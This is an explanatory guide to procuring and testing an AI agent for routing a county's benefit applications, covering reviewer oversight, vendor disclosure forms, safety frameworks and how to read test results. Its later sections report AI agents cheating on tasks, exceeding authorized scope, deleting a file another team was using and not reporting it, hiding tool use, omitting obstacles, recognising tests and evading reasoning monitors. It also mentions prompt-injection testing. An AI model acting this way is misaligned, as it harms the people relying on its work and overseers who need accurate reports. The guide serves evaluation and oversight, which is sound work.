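The EU has its own version of the "principal basis" argument. Under Article 6(3), a provider may conclude that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The exception does not cover systems that profile people. According to Lewis Silkin, the provider must document its reasoning before it sells the system, and national authorities may ask to see it. The Irish city should also ask to see it, and treat a refusal as a reason not to buy.

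### Making oversight accountable

Both sets of rules leave the buyer to work out what a competent overseer does. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that teams often point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. It lists what would count as evidence: a named reviewer, the decisions that person may take, the events that trigger an intervention, the route for escalating a problem, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

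In the county, the named person might be the supervisor of the intake team, with a deputy for holidays. The supervisor needs the authority to switch the agent off without first persuading the vendor or the department's director. The county also has to keep enough staff who can sort applications by hand. About 480 applications arrive each working day, so if those staff have been moved to other jobs, stopping the agent will create a backlog by the evening, and the supervisor will hesitate to do it. The cost of keeping these staff should be included when comparing the agent with the old process.

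It is easy to forget to calculate how much time reviewers have for each case. If three caseworkers each spend 100 hours a month checking the agent's choices, they have 1.8 minutes for each of the 10,000 applications, including the time it takes to open the file. That may be enough to see that a payslip is missing, but probably not to notice that the agent misread one, so naming a supervisor under those conditions mostly gives the county someone to blame for errors.

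The record should show the agent's choice, the reviewer's choice, the reason for any change and the time the reviewer took. Agreement alone is weak evidence of careful review, because a reviewer who checks everything and finds no errors will agree with the agent as often as one who approves everything without checking. The time spent on each review helps to distinguish the two.

### Why reviewers miss errors

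In experiments going back decades, people with an automated aid have overlooked mistakes they would otherwise catch. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. The gauges showed all the students everything they needed, but some students also had a computer that alerted them to events. When the computer failed to give an alert, the students who had it responded correctly to 59% of events, compared with 97% for those without it.

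Expertise gives human reviewers some protection against wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

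Neither experiment involved benefits caseworkers, who know the local rules and may distrust a new system. But caseworkers have less time per file than a radiologist in a study, and after the system has routed many files correctly, they have good reason to stop looking closely.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies and uses this kind of evidence to argue that people cannot provide the oversight that most of the policies require, and that promising human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems. Green proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt a system, rather than simply having them drop the reviewers.

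That demand is reasonable because an employer can test its reviewers. Airport security agencies have long done so with software that inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of ordinary bags and records whether the screener notices. Designers can also reduce over-reliance on AI advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) gave 199 people an AI adviser for choices about healthy meals. People who had to take an extra step before using the advice, such as making their own choice first, followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice with an explanation straight away. They also liked these designs less, so a county that lets its caseworkers pick the screen they prefer may get one that makes them more likely to follow wrong advice.

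### Testing the county's reviewers

Suppose county staff prepare 400 test cases and plant a wrong routing in 40 of them. They mix the test cases into the normal work without telling the reviewers which cases are tests, and remove them before any letter goes to an applicant. The reviewers catch 26 of the 40 wrong routings, or 65%.

The agent handles 10,000 real applications a month. If it routes 2% of them wrongly, reviewers who catch 65% of the errors will correct 130 and miss 70. Over a year, that leaves 840 households in the wrong queue despite human review.

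The 70 is a rough figure because the test used only 40 planted errors. The true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 78%, which means between 44 and 100 missed errors a month. The test probably also overstates the reviewers' catch rate, because one test case in ten was wrong, compared with one real case in fifty, and people find rare things harder to spot. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Searching pictures is different from reading payslips, but the county would do better to plant fewer errors at a time over several months than 40 in a week.

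The county also needs to count how many of the 360 correct routings the reviewers wrongly changed, which a test that counts only the planted errors would miss. Suppose they wrongly changed 18, or 5%. At that rate, in a normal month they would wrongly change 490 of the 9,800 correct routings while fixing 130 wrong ones, and applicants would be better off without the review.

If the results are poor, the county has several things to try:

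- It can give reviewers more time by having them check fewer cases. They might look at every application the agent sends to the missing-documents queue, where a mistake delays a sound claim, and only a sample of the rest.
- It can hide the agent's choice on some cases until the caseworker has made their own.
- It can add a second reviewer. If two people each miss 35% of errors independently, only about 25 of the 200 get past both. The real number would be higher, because an error that fools one caseworker is likely to fool another.
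- It can press the vendor for a more accurate agent. Halving the error rate to 1% would cut the missed errors from 70 to 35, with no change in the reviewers.
- It can stop the agent from choosing the missing-documents queue and leave that decision to staff.

Appeals catch some of the remaining errors, but only if applicants learn that something has gone wrong. Someone who hears nothing for six weeks may assume the office is slow. The county could write to everyone whose application it has marked incomplete, naming the missing document and giving a phone number to call if they have already sent it.

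### Purchases that never reach the review

All this work depends on somebody noticing that the county is acquiring AI. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees who dealt with technology purchasing or governance in seven US cities. They held the interviews between December 2023 and June 2024, and also read the cities' purchasing handbooks and AI policies. They concluded that cities get most of their AI without a formal competition, the stage at which most proposed reforms would apply.

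The most common gap is the spending threshold. Below a certain sum, which varies by city, employees can buy what they like with a government purchasing card. One procurement director explained that thresholds use price to sort projects by risk. Price is a tolerable measure of risk for furniture but not for AI, because a free chatbot can give a resident wrong advice about benefits as easily as an expensive one. An IT director told Johnson and colleagues that his department had little control over purchases below the threshold and often could not see them. In his city, an employee had used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its vendor.

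Free trials and donations can escape in the same way because no money changes hands. Cooperative or "piggyback" purchases can too, because a city that joins another government's contract often does not reopen the terms. Some of the cities closed part of the gap; one sent anything involving a vendor, including gifts, through central review.

AI features that arrive in software a city already uses are harder to catch, because there may be no purchase. Six of the interviewees said they struggled to turn off such features in software their city depended on. One city stopped paying for Zoom because staff were uncomfortable with its AI notetaker, but few governments could drop their email or case-management system so easily. Kim and Kesari found that states also acquire AI when they renew broader technology contracts that now include it. Even the federal inventory is of limited help, because OMB's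 *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) has agencies report certain widely used commercial AI in consolidated form. An entry showing that an agency has a chatbot may not show that someone uses it to screen complaints.

The claim about "most" AI is an informed judgement, because nineteen interviews cannot establish what share arrives by each route. The researchers found their first cities through professional contacts, and the sample leans towards large cities. Small governments may well do worse, since employees in the smaller cities more often felt behind and knew less about where to get help.

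Three of the seven cities had set up an AI review separate from the purchasing process so that it could cover free and cheap tools. Staff sorted requests by risk to save time for the difficult ones. One reviewer told colleagues, "If it's low risk, I'll approve it, and you'll be on your way tomorrow!" Quick answers give employees less reason to go around the review. Reviewers also need the power to refuse. In a city whose policy made the review compulsory, an IT director turned down a vendor that called basic performance information "proprietary". Elsewhere, reviewers without that power could not stop purchases from vendors that failed to meet the city's standards.

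The county could easily acquire its benefits agent by one of these routes. The company that supplies its case-management software might add "smart routing" in a free update, and an administrator might switch it on. The county can guard against this by basing the need for review on how the AI will be used, not what it costs. Under that rule, nobody connects AI to applicants' files until the reviewer has classified the use, whether the AI came from a tender, a free trial or a software update. The county can then ask its existing software suppliers which AI features they have already turned on.

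## Asking vendors for evidence and reading what they disclose

Once the county has put its benefits agent in the top class, it has to get the evidence from the vendor. Most buyers start with a standard form, which saves them from writing their own questions and makes bidders easier to compare. But a vendor can fill in every field without giving any test results.

### The GovAI Coalition's FactSheet

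The vendor form that US state and local governments are most likely to use is the GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet. According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*, vendors were hesitant when city staff asked how their products handled privacy and data, and staff in other governments had the same problem. About 50 agencies met in November 2023 to work on it together, and their coalition published the FactSheet in March 2024. *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* (Andrews, 2026) reports that the coalition had more than 3,000 members from over 900 agencies by April 2026. San José's council had just approved the coalition's move to an independent non-profit.

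The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* contains 23 open questions, which a vendor answers in its own words for each AI system. The questions about testing cover the test data, the performance metrics and the "current level of performance on these metrics". The vendor also states whether anyone has studied the system's bias or accuracy, and whether the agency can read the study. The questions about controls cover how often the vendor updates the model, whether a customer can stay on the old version, and which conditions make errors more likely. The vendor also explains how staff can oversee the tool by monitoring it, overwriting its output and reporting problems.

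The form covers much of what the county needs, but it predates this kind of purchase. It has no question about which actions an agent can take without approval, how to stop it, or whether anyone has tested it against instructions hidden in an uploaded document.

According to the GovAI Coalition, vendors that join its registry pledge to complete and maintain a FactSheet for every AI system they intend to sell to government. The coalition mainly checks that the sheets are complete, not that they are accurate, so if the county finds its vendor in the registry, it knows only that the vendor filled in the form.

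### Forms from the security and health sectors

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security standards for cloud services, has a much longer form, the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026). Vendors answer self-assessment questions such as "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" and have space to justify their answers and supply evidence. The questions follow the alliance's AI Controls Matrix, which has 247 control objectives in 18 areas, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026).

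This form covers attacks more thoroughly than the FactSheet does. The matrix includes controls for testing new versions before accepting them, filtering malicious inputs, checking outputs and setting security boundaries for agents. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*, which lists the controls in an earlier version of the matrix, also has entries for human supervision and bias assessment.

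Many of the questionnaire's questions only establish whether a process exists. A vendor that filters malicious instructions can truthfully answer yes whether its filter stops 99% of them or 40%. The county should therefore spend its time on the evidence column. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) advises auditors to check whether a customer makes its vendors document what their agents can do and which controls apply. According to the alliance's *Filling in the AI‑CAIQ* (2025), a vendor can also obtain "STAR for AI Level 1" by filing its completed questionnaire in the alliance's registry. This label is based on the vendor's own answers, although it sounds like a certificate.

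The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose supporters include hospitals and AI vendors, uses a short "model card" that describes a single product. For usefulness, fairness and safety, the vendor gives the result, its interpretation, the type of test and a description of the test data.

A vendor's test results depend on where the test data came from. The instructions from CHAI (2024) call a test "internal" if its data came from the same population as the training data, "external" if the data came from a different population, and "local" if it came from the same institution. Suppose the county's vendor developed its agent on applications from Ohio. A test on other Ohio applications would be internal, one on applications from Oregon would be external, and only one on the county's own applications would be local. The vendor could truthfully report 95% accuracy from the Ohio test, and the agent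 could still do much worse in the county.

The card also covers whether the product needs human oversight and what clinicians should do at each step. The vendor has to name the underlying model and its version. CHAI recommends issuing a new card when the vendor changes that model or discovers a new risk, and tells users to ask for an updated card every year.

Health vendors had a legal reason to prepare this kind of information. DIHI's *'Model Facts' v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*, from Duke University's health innovation institute, describes a federal rule that, from January 2025, required 31 attributes to be disclosed for AI products distributed by vendors of electronic health records. A benefits office has no such rule to rely on. CHAI's *Applied Model Card* also still describes the card as a draft, and vendors choose which metrics to report on it.

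A fourth form is the *AI Self-Reporting Addendum* (2026) from GovRAMP, which vets the security of cloud products for state and local governments. It has 37 items, and GovRAMP asks vendors to keep each answer under 500 characters. Vendors state whether AI features are on by default, whether administrators can turn them off, and whether they can delay or reverse a model update. GovRAMP does not request test results in the form, which it describes as a first step in due diligence, not a full procurement tool. The form would suit the county's existing software suppliers, which may have added AI to products the county already uses.

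| Form | Testing | Controls | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI Coalition FactSheet | Test data, metrics, current results, any study of bias or accuracy | Updates, known limits, security certifications | Monitoring, overwriting outputs, reporting problems |
| Cloud Security Alliance questionnaire | Whether the vendor has a testing process, with evidence | Input and output filters, boundaries for agents, audits | Human supervision as one control among many |
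| CHAI model card | Result, type of test and test data under each heading | Model version, maintenance, known risks | Whether a person must be involved, and at which step |
| GovRAMP addendum | No test results | Data use, turning AI off, delaying or reversing updates | Usage logs, notices to users |

For the benefits agent, the county could send bidders the FactSheet and replace its performance question with CHAI's fields for the result, type of test and test data. It could also add the security questionnaire's questions about agents and malicious inputs.

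### What vendors leave blank

In a study published in April 2026, Kuehnert and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, examined what vendors write in the FactSheet. They collected 39 sheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025. Two researchers independently scored the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure) and settled disagreements by discussion. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

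Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 sheets getting the top score. Twenty-two sheets got the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote that its data was "collected with proprietary methods", and another that it had used "tens of thousands of images", without saying what the images showed. When invited to share their policies on responsible AI, many vendors left the field blank, gave a broken link or wrote that the work was still in progress.

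More than half of the sheets, 21 of 39, reported no performance results. In 18 of those, the vendor referred to a metric but gave no number. Other vendors gave a number without describing the test, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". If the county's vendor reported that figure for its agent, the county might expect 1,000 of its 10,000 monthly applications to be routed wrongly, but it would not know whether the errors delayed sound claims or only sent incomplete ones to the wrong desk. One vendor answered the performance question by citing a 70 to 90 percent cut in report-writing time, which is a sales argument and does not show whether the reports were right.

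A low score means the sheet lacks information, not that the product is bad. Kuehnert and colleagues did not check whether the claims were true, so even a sheet with a high score could be wrong. These vendors had also chosen to take part in a transparency effort, and vendors that don't may well disclose less.

### Why vendors hold back

Vendors gave the researchers several reasons. They assume anything they write to a government will become public under freedom-of-information laws and reach their competitors. One vendor called its methods "our edge." Small firms without lawyers worried most about what they could safely put in writing. Because the coalition publishes completed sheets in a searchable registry, some vendors also treat the form as advertising, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Many vendors cannot answer questions about training data because they built their product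 on another company's model and that company has not told them.

Some buyers give vendors little reason to prepare test results. One city finance specialist told the researchers, "I don't care about the programming", and wanted to know only how the product would solve the city's problem.

These reasons justify some blanks better than others. A vendor can fairly keep its prompts secret, and it cannot describe training data it has never seen. But it needs only a set of applications with known correct answers to count how often its finished agent chooses the wrong queue. The vendor may fear that a competitor will quote the number or that a buyer will misread it, so the county could accept the test report separately from the public form. The county's lawyers should first check whether state law would let it keep the report confidential.

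Some vendors treat even their test results as secret. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes an agency buying translation software through a competitive bid. One vendor claimed its accuracy figure was proprietary, although the agency needed it to compare the bidders. The county can prevent this argument by stating in its tender that a bid without test results will get no points for performance.

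Kuehnert and colleagues argue that the FactSheet still works as the start of a conversation, but that buyers go wrong when they treat it as a finished assessment. A privacy specialist at one city said a vendor had answered more openly because it knew the form "wasn't a 'gotcha.'" A vague answer also gives the buyer something to ask about. For example, one vendor wrote that it managed bias through mandatory human review, so a buyer could ask who the reviewers are and what they look for. The researchers advise governments to combine the sheet with audits, pilots or tests, and the coalition not to certify quality based on the sheet alone.

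This is sensible advice, though the support for it comes from interviews with people who were already committed to the coalition. The study did not measure how often a follow-up question produced the missing number. The county will have the most success getting answers before it chooses a winner, while the vendor still wants the sale. It should set a deadline for written follow-up answers and score the bids only after that date. It also has to treat competing bidders fairly. According to the City of San José, the coalition keeps private companies out of activities that may involve procurement so that they do not get disqualified from later bids.

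The study also weakens the case for relying on mandatory forms. Kim and Kesari, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, proposed that states require fact sheets from vendors. More vendors would then submit one, but they could still leave out the results unless the state rejected incomplete answers.

### Reading a developer's safety framework

When the county asks about the underlying model, the vendor may send a link to the developer's safety framework, which California law now requires large developers to publish. These documents are long and look rigorous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses how much they commit developers to do.

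The researchers, from the AI safety organisation SaferAI, scored 12 frameworks that developers had published after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a developer identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. The researchers scored each criterion from 0 to 100%, giving more credit for a firm promise than for a statement that the company "may consider" something. Two researchers gave the initial scores and two others reviewed them.

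Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The benchmark was deliberately demanding, since aviation has had decades to develop its practices. But a developer that matched the best existing framework on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most developers could have improved a great deal by copying their competitors. All 12 developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

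The scores measure written commitments, not conduct. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. A careful developer that publishes little would score badly. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24%. Small differences in score mean very little. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but other assessments that also count research and model cards put Google DeepMind well ahead.

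The ranking is also out of date for at least one developer. Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic released a new one in February 2026. They also did not score a separate compliance framework Anthropic published in December 2025. A buyer should read the developer's current framework rather than rely on its old score.

The wording of a framework matters more now that California can fine a large developer for breaking its own. Stelling and colleagues note that the law is still unclear on what counts as a violation. But a developer that has written only that it "may" pause a dangerous project can hardly break its framework by continuing the project. The county can test a framework by crossing out every commitment that depends on words such as "may" or "as appropriate" and seeing what remains. It still has to question the vendor about the agent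 itself.

### Asking questions that need a document

The FactSheet already requests current performance figures, and most vendors in the study left them out, so better wording alone will not fix the problem. The county also has to name which document would count as an answer and decide in advance what it will do if the vendor does not have it. Here are five weak questions, each with a stronger version for the benefits agent.

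| Weak question | Strong question | Document that counts as an answer |
|---|---|---|
| How accurate is the agent? | In your latest test on benefit applications, how many complete applications did the agent send to the missing-documents queue? Where did the applications come from, and who decided the correct queue? | Test report with counts for each queue, the source of the cases, the date and the version tested |
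| How do you manage bias? | How often does the agent choose the wrong queue for applications in Spanish compared with English, and for handwritten forms compared with typed ones? | Table of errors for each group, with the number of applications tested |
| Is the agent secure? | How many times did testers hide instructions in an uploaded document, and how often did the agent follow them? What did you fix, and did you test it again? | Security test report with attempts and successes, and the results of the retest |
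| Is there a human in the loop? | Which actions can the agent complete before a caseworker sees them? How does our supervisor stop it, and what happens to applications it has already started? | List of the agent's permissions, administrator's guide and log of a test in which someone stopped the agent |
| How often do you update the model? | Which developer's model and version does the agent use today? When that changes, can we stay on the old version while we test the new one, and for how long? | Component list with the model version, notes from the last update and instructions for going back |

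A vendor can answer every question in the left-hand column with a sentence from its brochure. For example, it can claim a "human in the loop" even if a caseworker sees the file only after the agent has sent the applicant a letter. To answer the stronger question, the vendor must list the letter among the agent's actions, and the county can then decide whether a caseworker should approve it before it goes out.

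"We have not tested that" is an acceptable answer to some of these questions. If the vendor says it has never tested the agent on handwritten forms, the county can run its own test or keep those forms away from the agent. The county learns much less from a vendor that promises "rigorous testing across diverse inputs". It could give full points for a document, some points for a written commitment to supply it before the agent handles real applications, and none for a general description.

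When a document arrives, the county should first check that it covers the product on offer. A report may describe the developer's model without the vendor's software around it, or a version the vendor has since replaced. If the report covers an older version, the vendor should repeat the test on the one the county will receive. The county should also ask to speak to someone who worked on the test, since a salesperson may not know which cases the vendor excluded.

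## Judging test results and running your own tests

Suppose the vendor sends the county a proper test report, on the right product and version, with a failure rate of zero. That result can be strong evidence or almost none, depending on what the testers did and how many times they did it.

### Seven questions about a result

Readers can practise judging test results on one from OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra*. The test examined whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

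A buyer should first ask which version the testers used. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a vendor who says its product "runs on Astra" could mean either. Results also depend on the configuration. OpenAI ran Sol without the safeguards it adds to the released product, so customers may have seen a rate lower than 48%.

It also matters which tools and instructions the model had, because a small change to them can reverse a result. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told Astra that the test measured its ability to play chess and left a chess engine available to it. Astra used the engine in all 20 games and never disclosed this. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as relying on one's own thinking, Astra did not use the engine in any of five games.

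Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found a less consistent effect in a larger study for the security firm Dreadnode. The study gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions, and auditors checked all 1,518 runs. The strictest instructions cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to. The county should therefore ask the vendor which instructions it used in its test and check that the product ships with the same ones.

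A test's tasks determine what its result measures. OpenAI designed its test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and the test shows whether a model stays on an authorized target. The county would learn more from a test that gives the agent an unreadable payslip and checks whether it flags the file or guesses.

The number of runs matters because zero failures in 20 runs and zero in 2,000 both come out as 0%.

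Testers also differ on what counts as a failure. The UK's AI Security Institute says a model cheats when it pursues its goal by breaking an explicit ban or by acting outside the scope of the task, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). In the institute's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs. OpenAI's figure for the same model was 48%. The tasks and definitions were different, so both figures can be right, but a vendor could cite whichever suited it.

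Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, writes that testers usually rely on people or AI judges to spot cheating, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants shortcuts that a program can detect when the agent takes them. In the Dreadnode study, models under the ordinary instructions passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. A buyer who saw only the pass rate would have overestimated the share of tasks solved without cheating by more than half.

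The buyer should ask who ran the test. A developer knows its own model best but also wants to sell it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game them. Outside testers may depend on the developer for access or business.

Finally, the county should ask how many tests the vendor ran and which cases it excluded, because the report may leave these out. Suppose an agent fails on 1% of cases and the vendor runs ten separate tests of 300 cases each. There is about a 40% chance that the agent passes every case in at least one test, and the vendor could truthfully show the county only that test.

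A buyer should also look for later corrections. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and amended it six days later. According to the change log in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company clarified which alignment tests it had built after training. It also added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings."

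### Why a good model can make a bad product

A developer tests its model with its own instructions and tools. The vendor replaces both and adds software the developer has never seen, which can cause faults that no test of the model alone would find. For example, the vendor's scanning program might drop the second page of a two-page upload, which contains the applicant's payslip. The model would read the first page perfectly but send the application to the missing-documents queue because it never received the payslip.

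Protections can get lost in the same way. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. A vendor that builds a benefits agent on the same model does not get the Codex instructions, so it has to write and test its own. Otherwise, the county could end up with an agent that does not report when it could not open a file.

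If the county's product has one agent that reads documents and another that picks the queue, testing them separately may miss what they do together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Some agents rarely cheated when working alone, but 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

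A product may also be much safer than the model's own test results suggest, for example if it lets the model choose only among three queues and blocks every other action. In either case, only a test of the finished product can show how safe it is.

### How much a clean result proves

Let *p* be the chance that the agent fails on any one case, and *n* the number of cases in the test. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

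(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Test cases with no failures | Highest failure rate the test leaves open | County cases a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 1,000 |
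| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

If a vendor reports 300 clean runs, its agent could therefore still get 100 of the county's 10,000 monthly applications wrong. The vendor needs about 3,000 clean runs to support a claim that the agent's failure rate is below 0.1%. The true rate may be far lower than the bound, but the test cannot show that.

The shortcut is inaccurate for very small tests. For Hoang's five games without the chess engine, 3/*n* would give 60%, while the exact equation gives 45%. Five clean games are therefore consistent with a model that uses the engine almost half the time, although they do show a real change from 20 out of 20. A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so one failure in 300 is consistent with a rate as high as 1.6%.

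Above all, this assumes that the test cases resemble the real ones. If the vendor tested 3,000 typed applications but a fifth of those the county receives are phone photographs of handwritten forms, the 0.1% bound covers only the typed ones, and testing more typed applications would not extend it to the photographed ones.

The cases also have to be independent. If the county runs the same 30 applications 100 times each, it gets 3,000 runs but learns about only 30 applications. The product must not change during the test or afterwards. Whoever marks the results has to catch every failure. If the marker notices only half of them, the failure rate could still be 2% after 300 apparently clean runs.

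### Reading a public ranking

On 1 December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its own safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, and 20 models have one. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

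GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rates, at 50.9% and 62.8% respectively.

Every model in the comparison faced the same scenarios, which Gray Swan keeps private so that they stay out of training data. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, although it also sells private evaluations to developers. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is very unlikely to be due to chance. If two vendors offer the county similar agents and one agent runs on Gemini 3.8 Flash, the county has good reason to demand more evidence from that agent's vendor.

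Small gaps between scores mean much less. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so the county should not choose between vendors because one model scored 4.1% and another 8.0%. The models' ranking also depends on the hazard being tested. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, the kind of hidden-instruction attack that CAISI tested. For an agent that opens documents from strangers, that test may matter more than the one on cheating.

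A failure rate from a test applies to a caseload only when the test cases come from that caseload. Gray Swan's scenarios are not a random sample of benefit applications, so multiplying its scores by the county's caseload would produce meaningless numbers: 80 cheated applications a month with GPT-6.2 Astra and 6,280 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. A test of cheating has to give the agent an opportunity to cheat, which most of the county's files may not. The average also gives each scenario equal weight, however rare the situation is in real work. And the score leaves out honest mistakes, such as misreading a date, which could easily be the county's largest problem.

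### Reading risk reports and system cards

Developers also publish longer documents arguing that a model is safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. Two outside reviews help a buyer judge how far to trust such a conclusion.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, published the first on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low. But they thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its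 methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

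METR had much more access for its second review, which covered the section on AI that speeds up AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. METR also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

When a review's conclusion depends on models' limited capabilities, it goes out of date as models improve. This one covers models as of 15 July 2026, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5. A public report may look better than the full record, so the county should ask whether an outsider has seen the unredacted version. Where a developer can veto a review, the public may never see the least favorable ones. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful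 oversight.

A different weakness of system cards is that the model may recognise the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra more often showed signs of knowing it was being evaluated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also quotes the card's finding that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

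A low misconduct rate in the card may therefore be lower than the rate in ordinary use, though this does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it. The county should discount results most for tests that tempt a model to break a rule, and less for tests of plain accuracy, since suspecting a test does not make a blurred payslip easier to read. The county can reduce the problem in its own tests by using real files in their usual format, with nothing that labels them as tests.

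### Choosing cases for an acceptance test

An acceptance test is a test the buyer runs on the finished product before agreeing to use it. Singapore's 2025 Global AI Assurance Pilot, which organised such tests on a larger scale than most, paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The government-backed AI Verify Foundation and the country's media and technology regulator ran the pilot. The organisers concluded that nobody had the right test data ready and that creating it took work. They also advised testers to check the steps inside a product as well as its final output, and to use AI to judge outputs only after calibrating it against human judgements. The pilot produced case studies and advice, so the county cannot use it to estimate how often such products fail.

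Unlike most of those organisations, the county has years of closed applications. It could draw 1,000 complete applications at random from the past year. Because none of them lack documents, any that the agent sends to the missing-documents queue would be a sound claim delayed by mistake. The old routing may have been wrong, so two experienced caseworkers should separately decide the correct queue for each file, without seeing the agent's choice, and a third should settle disagreements. At five minutes a file, the first two will need about 167 hours in total. The county should not show the vendor the files before the test, because the vendor could tune the agent to them.

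A random sample contains few of the rarer cases. If 8% of applicants write in Spanish, the 1,000 files will include only about 80 Spanish ones, and even if the agent makes no errors on those, its error rate on Spanish applications could still be almost 4%. The county should draw an extra 300 Spanish applications and an extra 300 handwritten ones, and report the results for each group separately. It also needs a sample of incomplete applications, to see how many the agent sends straight to routine processing.

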